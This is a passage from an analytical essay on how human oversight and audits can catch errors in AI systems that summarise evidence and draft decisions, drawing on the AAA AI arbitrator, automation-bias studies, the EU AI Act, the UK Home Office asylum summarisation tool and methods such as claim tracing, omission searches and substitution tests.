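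The system accepts only cases that the parties can argue from documents alone. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, points out that this rule excludes disputes that depend on witnesses' credibility. The human arbitrator can therefore read everything the AI system had, which removes the best reason for deferring to whoever heard the case first.

The American Arbitration Association describes the procedure in *AI Arbitrator*. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal sources. The system summarises them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. It then produces an overview of the case with a timeline, which both sides can comment on. After that, the parties see nothing until the final award. The system analyses the key issues, the human arbitrator reviews the analysis, and the system drafts an award with citations to the record.

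Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI system. The human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and normally has to issue the award within five business days of the feedback stage. The AI system selects the arbitrator from the association's roster, but a party can object to the choice, for example because of bias.

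The parties' review helps catch errors in the description. A builder will notice if the summary leaves out an invoice or gets the completion date wrong, and the opposing side has a reason to correct errors that favour the builder. Litigants often suspect that a judge did not understand their case, and this review lets them find out while there is still time to correct any misunderstanding.

But the parties cannot catch an error that first appears in the analysis or the draft award. Suppose the approved summary reports a two-week delay and a late change to the plans, and the draft then states that the builder caused the delay. Neither side sees that statement until the human arbitrator has signed the award. After signing, the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

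Confirming a summary also doesn't make it complete. The arbitrator may consider only what the parties submitted, so the summary will omit any fact that neither side mentioned. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter*, smaller companies and people representing themselves account for nearly 40% of the association's commercial and construction cases. Someone without a lawyer may approve an accurate summary without realising that it lacks the fact the claim depends on.

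Software faults can also introduce errors. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for July 2026 list a known fault in which the overview may state that the claimant filed no position statement, even though the claimant filed one and the system has it. A claimant who checks the overview will notice the error. The association asks users who encounter this fault to contact it so that it can confirm the arbitrator has everything.

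There is little evidence yet about the quality of the awards. The system had issued none as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The American Arbitration Association advertises cases that finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. It now attributes these figures to "early results", but they cannot have started as a record of live cases, because its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing". The association's page gives no figures for accuracy.

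Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know how often human review confirms or overturns the AI's decisions. That number would be ambiguous, because if arbitrators approved 98% of drafts unchanged, the drafts might be excellent or the arbitrators might be signing whatever they receive.

### Accepting the machine's answer

A sole arbitrator in Quebec seems to have done something close to that, in a case unconnected with the association's system. In August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed a claim in a dispute with Santé Québec, the province's health agency. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec Court Weighs In on AI Use in Arbitration*, the award's analysis cited five nonexistent authorities (three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award) and a real tribunal decision that did not support the point. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026. According to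 Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this was the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning, and the court still allowed arbitrators to use AI as an aid. The errors concerned law, but an arbitrator can accept an invented fact just as easily.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which 27 radiologists assigned risk categories to breast scans after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%, so experience reduced the bias but did not remove it.

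The effect is smaller but still present in people trained to work with language models. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice was sound.

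Limiting a reviewer to one step is not enough in itself to reduce this, since the radiologists had a narrow task and still followed the suggestion. The effort needed to check seems to matter more. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. People relied less on the AI's wrong answers when the explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze themselves.

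Reviewing only the AI's description of the facts can make checking easier. A reviewer can check whether the hourly rate fell to $25 by opening the pay slip, but must reconstruct the whole case to disagree with the AI about whether a worker qualifies. Reviewing the description alone should therefore reduce automation bias for statements with a source attached. It should help much less with omissions, because finding one still means searching the file, and little with judgments such as "unreasonable", because no document contains the answer. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by having some reviewers check a whole decision and others check only its description of the facts or its application of the rule, with the same errors planted in both.

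For the application step, the order of work may matter more than the size of the task. A human arbitrator could write down a provisional answer on each key issue before opening the AI's analysis, as the trial judge in *Anderson* did before turning to the lawyer's draft. This takes time, which reduces the savings, but it gives the arbitrator an answer to compare with the draft. Software can enforce this order, although until its July 2026 release the association's system had a fault that let arbitrators proceed to the amounts before completing the required feedback on the key issues. Software cannot make arbitrators think through the issues, and they can still complete the form without reading the evidence.

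### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws to address automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. How demanding the oversight measures are depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

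The Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes deciding who gets public benefits. It also includes helping judicial authorities to research and interpret "facts and the law" and to apply the law to a set of facts, along with similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. So the list covers description, interpretation and application. But Article 14 doesn't require anybody to check these steps separately, or to give the overseer the record. A regulator might accept the argument that nobody can correctly interpret a summary without access to its sources, but the article doesn't state this.

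A description tool might also escape Article 14. Article 6 exempts a system that performs only a "preparatory task" for one of the listed uses and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. A company that sells software for summarising benefit claims could present it as file preparation. An opponent would reply that a summary that omits the worker's protest can decide the case, and that evaluating somebody's finances or conduct amounts to profiling. The Act's protection for descriptions depends heavily on which reading prevails.

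Article 86 gives a person who suffers a significant adverse decision the right to ask for an explanation, if the decision was based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A worker who learns that the agency found no objection could then produce the email. But the explanation comes after the decision, and the article includes no right to see the description or have it corrected.

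In *YS and Others* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether immigration applicants could see the internal memos on their cases. It held that the facts about an applicant in such a memo were personal data, which the applicant had a right to access, but that the legal analysis was not. The ruling interpreted an earlier data protection directive, but its distinction is close to the one between describing a case and applying the rule.

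None of the Article 14 duties apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them, and it took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III. According to the trade federation Leaseurope, the high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, and high-risk systems embedded in products now have until 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so it appears to apply from the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those are among the postponed ones, so claimants may struggle to use it before December 2027.

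### Matching reviewers to steps

The table below shows who should review each step at an agency whose AI system describes cases and proposes verdicts. "Afresh" means that a reviewer who opens a case need not defer to the AI's answer, not that someone has to open every case.

| Step | Best-placed reviewer | Standard of review | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description: facts that never reached the record | The person affected and any opposing party | A credible new fact reopens the description | They may be the only people who know it |
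| Description: facts in the surviving record | A second model that searches the file, with a person to open the sources and an expert to sample cases | Afresh | The reviewer can see everything the describer had |
| Description: live evidence that has gone | A domain expert with access to outside sources | Accept direct observations unless evidence contradicts them; decide inferences afresh | The agent had evidence that the reviewer lacks, but may have misread it |
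| Rule interpretation | The body responsible for the rule, subject to independent review | Afresh | One answer governs every later case |
| Application of precise conditions | Tested software, with an adjudicator for exceptions | Afresh | Repeating the work is cheap and the answer is usually clear |
| Application of standards such as "unreasonable" | A trained adjudicator who answers before seeing the AI's verdict, with guidance informed by a public panel | Afresh towards the AI; later reviewers defer to the adjudicator if the answer is reasonable and rests on the right rule | The answer needs judgment, and seeing the AI's verdict first may sway it |

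## How to audit the description step

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a language model to describe part of the evidence. An official interviews the claimant, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript into a short summary for the civil servant who grants or refuses protection. Here the transcript is the record, and the summary is the description.

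The department tried the tool in two offices in 2024. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), technical specialists read every summary before any decision-maker used it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. Reviewers then checked a sample of decisions made with and without the tool, upheld a similar proportion of each, and concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality. But that conclusion covers only the summaries the specialists had approved, because the trial did not test what decision-makers would do with the 9% that were removed.

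The comparison was probably also too small to detect the effect of a faulty summary. The evaluation doesn't state how many decisions the reviewers sampled, but the pilot logged only 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. EIN, a British immigration law news service, quotes a report in which 42% of asylum decisions sampled in May 2025 had significant or fail errors. Suppose the same was true during the pilot and the reviewers examined every logged case. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups would be

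1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 × (1/334 + 1/95)) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. If 9% of summaries are faulty and one in five of those leads to a bad decision, the tool spoils less than 2% of decisions, which this comparison would almost certainly miss.

The pilot summaries also had no references to the transcript. The designers left them out to reduce technical complexity, and some decision-makers said the summaries saved them little time as a result. The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people answered the survey, so that is about six people. The minister Alex Norris (2026) cited both the 23% and the 9% in *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer to an MP's question about error rates.

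### After the rollout

The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. That October, the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, after six months of gathering ministers' answers and information releases. It reported that Home Office experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced from April to July, that nobody tells claimants when AI has summarised their interview, and that the department plans no independent audit. It called on the Home Office to suspend the tool.

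Norris had already set out the Home Office's defence in Parliament in April. He said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, that they cannot use the tool to decide one, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document. His successor, Anna Turley, conceded in August that asylum seekers "are not specifically told AI has been used". According to an earlier answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the department had never given claimants details of its processes or tools, and AI had not changed this.

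A duty to read everything is a safeguard if people follow it. In the pilot, however, decision-makers with a summary reviewed transcripts in about 49 minutes instead of 72, a saving of 32%. Somebody who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster, so Illingworth (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. But the pilot doesn't show whether decision-makers read faster or skipped parts. The Home Office could find out by logging which pages they open and for how long.

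### Forty-five failures in 203

Illingworth also reports that Home Office experts failed 45 of the 203 summaries they checked after the rollout. Illingworth's Substack article is a secondary source, but it links the figure to a Home Office response to a freedom of information request. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the same number of checks and failure rate, taken from Open Rights Group's full report, which draws on ministerial letters and information releases. Both accounts depend on the Home Office's own count, so their agreement makes a copying error unlikely but doesn't show that the experts marked the summaries correctly.

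The failure rate is 45/203, or 22%. With p for that share, n for the 203 checks and z = 1.96, a standard formula due to the statistician Edwin Wilson gives the 95% interval as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

which works out at about 17% to 28%. This assumes that the experts drew a simple random sample, in which every summary had the same chance of selection. The Home Office has not published how they chose. If they concentrated on long interviews or on the tool's first weeks, the true rate could lie well outside the interval.

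The 0.3% is less informative than it sounds. It compares the 203 checks with an estimated 70,000 cases, the department's average monthly caseload multiplied by four. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote, but it became operational only on 27 April, so three months' cases, about 55,000, would be a better guess. More importantly, the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its size, not the share of the total it covers. A random 203 would be about as informative for 7,000 summaries as for 70,000. However, a small share does leave the errors in the remaining summaries uncorrected. If 22% of 55,000 summaries would fail, about 12,000 faulty ones reached decision-makers.

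The marking raises further doubts. Of the 203 summaries, the experts passed 139 and failed 45, which leaves 19 unexplained. Summaries that failed or that a checker flagged went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. Open Rights Group therefore gives a second failure rate of 15% (30 of 203). But if the second reviewers saw only failed or flagged summaries, they could overturn a wrong fail but could not catch a wrong pass that no checker had flagged. The 15% is therefore likely to be too low, unless the second reviewers were too strict. Including a random selection of passed summaries in the second review would fix this.

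Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, and Open Rights Group calls them significantly higher, but the tests differed. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries for inaccuracy or missing information. After the rollout, a summary failed if the experts found it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gave it 2 or less for consistency. The marking form also has a score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail for a poor relevance score alone. The failure rate after the rollout might therefore have been even higher by the pilot's criteria.

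### Tracing every claim to its source

Suppose a claimant tells the interviewer, in answer to question 41, that men she took for police officers held her for two days after a demonstration. In answer to question 87, she adds that a month after she left the country, officers came to her mother's house looking for her. The AI summary reads, "Police detained the claimant for two days after a demonstration. She did not report any threats."

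*Claim tracing* starts from the description and checks it against the record. An auditor splits each sentence into single claims, since a sentence can be partly true. The first sentence of the summary contains four: that somebody detained the claimant, that they were police, that the detention lasted two days, and that it followed a demonstration. The auditor looks for each claim in the transcript and marks it as supported, contradicted or without a source. The auditor also checks whether the summary states each claim with the same certainty as the transcript. Here, the claimant only believed the men were police, but the summary states it as fact.

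Negative claims need a stricter test, so that the auditor doesn't take silence as confirmation. The claim "She did not report any threats" is supported only if the interviewer asked about threats and she denied them. If nobody asked, the auditor should mark the claim as unsupported.

References in the summary make the audit much less work, since the auditor can go straight to question 41. The auditor still needs to read the passage, because a model can cite a real answer that doesn't support its claim.

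Tracing cannot find the visit to the mother's house, because no sentence in the summary leads to question 87. A summary can also pass tracing when its statements are true but create a false impression. "She attended a demonstration in March. Police detained her in May" suggests a connection, even if the transcript shows that she was detained over a traffic fine. Nor can tracing detect errors in the transcript itself. If the interpreter said "mother" where the claimant said "aunt", a summary that repeats the mistake will pass. Claimants can correct the interview record, as Illingworth notes, but they don't see the summary.

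### Searching for what is missing

An *omission search* works in the opposite direction, from the transcript to the summary. Someone first turns the rule into questions. For asylum, these would include who harmed the claimant, why, whether the state could protect her, and what might happen if she returned. A reader who has not seen the summary then goes through the whole transcript and lists every fact that bears on those questions. The auditor compares this list with the summary only after it is finished, because a reader who starts with a fluent summary tends to look for the facts it mentions.

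The result is a second score,

recall = relevant facts in the description / relevant facts in the record.

A summary that contains nine of twelve relevant facts, all accurate, scores 100% on claim tracing and 75% on recall. But some facts matter more than others. The visit to the mother's house suggests that the police were still interested in the claimant after she left, and her claim may depend on it. An auditor should therefore name each missing fact and be able to fail a summary for omitting just one, which the Home Office's relevance score doesn't allow.

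Omission searches are slow. Decision-makers in the pilot needed over an hour per transcript without the tool, and an auditor who also has to list facts will need longer. The agency can supplement these searches with a faster test, in which it inserts a relevant answer into each of several copies of old transcripts, runs the tool, and counts how many of the planted facts appear in the summaries. Each check takes seconds because the auditor knows what to look for. However, the count applies only to the kinds of facts planted, and a planted answer may stand out more than a real one that the claimant mentions in passing.

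Even a perfect search cannot recover missing evidence, such as the answer to a question the interviewer never asked. Showing the claimant the summary might reveal such a gap. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, three barristers advised Open Rights Group that claimants are well placed to correct summaries of what they said, and that withholding the summaries is likely to be unlawful. They also warned of "material errors of fact", because no safeguard requires caseworkers to check a summary against its source.

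### Two descriptions of one interview

In a *double description*, two people or models describe the same record without seeing each other's work. An auditor then checks the transcript wherever the descriptions differ. This focuses the audit on doubtful passages and reveals loaded wording that tracing may miss. For example, if one description uses "fleeing" for the claimant and the other uses "leaving", the auditor should check what she said.

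The overlap between two lists can also indicate how much both describers missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one describer lists a relevant facts, the other lists b, and c appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ ab / c.

Suppose the first describer lists 12 relevant facts and the second lists 10, with 8 in common. Together they have found 14. The formula gives an estimated total of 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, so they have probably missed about one.

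The estimate assumes that a fact's being on one list makes it no more or less likely to be on the other. But both describers will tend to find the obvious facts and miss the obscure ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of missing facts too low. This problem would be especially bad with two copies of one model, so the second describer should be a person or a model from another developer. Both descriptions can still make the same mistake, so the auditor should trace some of the claims they share.

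### Changes that should not matter

An auditor can also edit the record and check whether the description changes when it shouldn't. Reordering the attachments, adding small talk about the journey to the interview, or correcting the punctuation should not change the relevant facts. The MORPH-1K benchmark tested models' lists of moral features in much the same way.

As with the application step, the auditor should first run the tool several times on the unedited transcript. If 4% of the relevant facts appear in some of these runs but not others, the auditor should worry about a 20% loss after adding small talk, but not a 5% loss.

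Choosing a harmless edit requires knowing the law. A claimant's name can indicate ethnicity or religion, and a fear of persecution may depend on either, so changing the name can affect the claim. An auditor who changes names to test for bias should pick cases in which neither is an issue. The auditor should also make some edits that ought to change the description. If the auditor changes "two days" to "two months" in the transcript, the summary should report two months.

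Stability tests don't require an expert to read every transcript, so an agency can run thousands of them, but they miss errors the tool makes consistently. The Home Office has refused to publish the tool's instructions, which limits outside testing. Illingworth reconstructed the instructions and ran the reconstruction a hundred times. This can show how a similar tool behaves, but the Home Office's version may differ.

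### How many files to open

None of these methods gives an error rate for the whole system unless the agency picks the files at random. To estimate a rate to within a margin E with 95% confidence, it needs a sample of about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²,

where p is the expected error rate. Someone with no idea of the rate can use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of five points, that means 385 files. If the agency expects the Home Office's 22%, 264 are enough for the same margin, but a margin of two points takes 1,648.

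Smaller caseloads need slightly fewer. In Britain, the Disclosure and Barring Service decides whom to ban from working with children or vulnerable adults. It attaches AI summaries to about 1,200 referrals a month without having published an accuracy figure, according to Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*. For a population of N files, the sample size becomes

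n / (1 + (n − 1)/N),

so 385 falls to 292 for one month's referrals. The service could also spread the checks over a year if it expects the error rate to stay steady.

Rare but serious errors call for a different calculation, the chance of seeing at least one example. For an error with rate p in n files, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor needs 299 files for a 95% chance of finding an error that occurs once in a hundred summaries. If none of the 299 files contains the error, the auditor can be fairly confident that its rate is below 1%.

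A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for one group. If speakers of one language make up 5% of claimants, a random sample of 385 will include only about 19 of them. Even if the audit finds no errors among those 19, the group's error rate could still be 15%. The Home Office acknowledged in its evaluation that its pilot was too small to test for different outcomes across all groups. To measure the error rate for a small group, an agency has to sample that group separately, then weight each group's results by its share of cases when calculating the overall rate.

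Voluntary reports can't replace checking a sample. Illingworth found that the Home Office inbox for problems with summaries received seven messages in four months. Decision-makers can't report omissions they can't see, so one would expect few messages whether the summaries are good or bad.

### Replacing the description

All these audits count errors, but they don't show which errors affect the decision. An agency can find that out with a *substitution test*, in which it repeats the decision using a better description.

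1. Draw a random sample of decided cases and keep the AI description of each.
2. Have two people prepare a verified description from the record without seeing the AI's version or the verdict. They settle their differences by going back to the record.
3. Run the application step on both descriptions, with the rule, the instructions and the decision-maker unchanged.
4. Count the cases in which the verdict changes.

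If an agency uses an AI system for the application step, it can check whether an error in the description was harmless by running that step again with the error corrected, whereas appeal courts can only estimate whether an error was harmless.

Some verdicts will change by chance, so the agency also needs to run the application step twice on the same verified description. Suppose it tests 400 cases. The verdict changes in 12 cases when the verified description is run twice, and in 32 when the AI description is replaced with the verified one. About 20 changes, or 5% of cases, are therefore due to the description. If 88 of the AI descriptions contained an error, roughly 23% of the faulty descriptions were materially wrong, which is almost exactly the share at which separate checks became worthwhile in the thousand-case example.

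The agency should count changes case by case, not just compare totals. If correct descriptions turn ten refusals into grants and ten grants into refusals, the overall grant rate stays the same even though twenty people got the wrong result. The Home Office's pilot compared overall proportions, which could have hidden such errors.

When people apply the rule, the same person can't decide a case twice without remembering it, so the agency can give each case to three decision-makers who work alone, two with the verified description and one with the AI's. The two with the verified description will sometimes disagree because the case is close. If the third disagrees with them more often than they disagree with each other, the excess is due to the description. The Home Office could run this test on the summaries its specialists removed from the pilot and the 45 its experts failed after the rollout,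 using closed cases so that nobody's claim is affected. It would learn how decision-makers handle bad summaries, which the pilot did not establish. Because these summaries are not a random sample, it would not learn how often bad summaries change decisions overall.

### Repairing one part at a time

Computer scientists have used substitution to find faults in other systems. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Besmira Nushi and colleagues studied a program that writes captions for photographs. One component listed words for what was in the picture, another composed possible captions, and a third chose the best. The researchers paid people to correct the output of one component, for example by deleting objects that weren't in the photo, and then ran the later components on the corrected version. Other people judged whether the final caption had improved.

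Repairing one component did not always improve the caption and sometimes made it worse. The components depended on each other, so a bad caption could not always be blamed on one of them. Errors in a description can interact in the same way. Suppose the AI description of the pay-cut case gives the local wage range as $22 to $28, which makes the cut look reasonable, and also omits the worker's email of protest. The worker wins only if the cut was unreasonable and the worker objected to it, so correcting either error alone does not change the verdict. An auditor who repairs one error at a time would call both harmless, although correcting them together changes the verdict. It therefore makes sense to replace the whole description first and then look for the sentences responsible, testing them in combination if necessary.

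Research on self-driving cars offers a finer measure than a changed verdict. A car's perception software describes the road, and its planning software chooses a route. Ordinary tests count how many objects the perception software gets wrong, but overlooking a parked car far behind is less serious than imagining one directly ahead. Jonah Philion and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). They gave a planner the true positions of the surrounding objects, and then the positions that the perception software had reported. For each moment in the near future, the planner produced a probability for every place the car might be. If P(x) is the probability of position x with the true objects and Q(x) the probability with the reported ones, the difference at that moment is

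D = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)),

summed over all positions. It is zero when the errors make no difference to the plan and grows as the plans diverge. The researchers added up the differences over the next few seconds.

An agency could use the same idea by running an AI application step 20 times on each description. If the verified description produces "eligible" 18 times and the AI description only 11 times, the most common verdict is the same, but errors in the AI description have turned a clear case into a close one. Counting only changed verdicts would miss this.

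Both kinds of test measure a description's effect on a particular decision-maker, which is a serious limitation if the decision-maker is faulty. If a planner ignores cyclists, failing to detect one doesn't change its plan, so the failure appears harmless. If a benefits system wrongly treats every resignation as an objection, leaving out the email never changes its verdict. The agency should therefore repeat part of the test with experts applying the rule. An omission that changes the experts' verdict but not the system's points to a fault in the application step.

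Substitution also can't correct errors in the verified description or recover lost evidence. An error can do harm even without changing the verdict. For example, an asylum claimant who loses either way may still need accurate reasons to appeal.

### When several agents share the work

If one AI agent collects documents, another summarises them and a third decides, an auditor must first find where an error began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, examined failures in 127 multi-agent systems and defined the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. This definition applies a substitution test to every step, though human annotators identified the errors by studying the logs.

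The researchers then asked language models to find the same errors. The best method named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Newer models may well do better. Still, reading a log produces only a hypothesis about the cause, and testing it means changing the step and rerunning the rest. *DoVer* (2025), a debugging method for multi-agent systems, does this by editing an agent's instructions or plan and restarting the task from that point. Its edits turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes. In some cases, several different changes could each fix the same task, so a failure may have no single responsible step.

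An agency that audits a chain of agents should save the material that passes from one to the next. It can then replace the summary without changing the collected documents, or add a missing document and rerun the summariser. If only the second repair corrects the verdict, the summary was faithful to an incomplete set of documents.

### What to keep

Auditors can't check an AI's description if it wasn't saved. Axon's Draft One software drafts police reports from body camera audio. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Axon had deliberately designed it not to store the original draft. Once an officer had edited the text, nobody could tell which words came from the software. If a report wrongly stated that a suspect had reached for a weapon, the officer could blame the AI, and there was no original draft to check that against.

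California addressed this in 2025 with Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026. A police report written wholly or partly with AI must say so and name the program. The officer must sign it to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the AI's first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report. The audit trail must identify at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage used to create the report.

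The first draft lets an auditor separate the software's errors from the officer's and see how much officers change. The link to the footage lets the auditor trace claims and search for omissions, but it doesn't guarantee that the footage is preserved. The minimum audit trail also leaves out the AI's instructions and settings, so an auditor may be able to show that a draft was wrong but not repeat the run that produced it.

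A fuller audit of any description tool needs the following material.

| What to keep | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The record exactly as the AI received it | To trace claims and search for omissions |
| The AI's first description | To measure its errors before anybody corrects them |
| Every later edit, with its author and time | To find out who introduced or removed an error |
| The model version, instructions and settings | To repeat the run and test small changes |
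| A log of which documents the decision-maker opened | To see whether they relied on the description alone |
| The rule as interpreted at the time, the verdict and the reasons | To run the substitution test |

Recording the version and settings may not be enough if the supplier has withdrawn the model, so the agency should run its stability tests while the model is still available. Keeping everything also creates a privacy risk, because asylum transcripts contain accounts of torture, sexual orientation and political activity, and storing a second copy gives thieves another target. An agency can reduce the risk by storing a link to the original transcript instead of a copy, provided nobody can alter or delete the original before the audit.

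Someone outside the agency also needs access to the material. In June 2026 Britain's information regulator ruled that the Home Office could withhold information about how it had evaluated its asylum AI pilots, because the information concerned the formulation of government policy and some of it had been provided in confidence (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Such grounds can justify refusing publication, but they are weaker reasons to refuse access to an inspector bound to secrecy. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to ask the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration to examine the tools. An inspector with access to the transcripts could draw a new random sample and mark it without seeing the department's scores.
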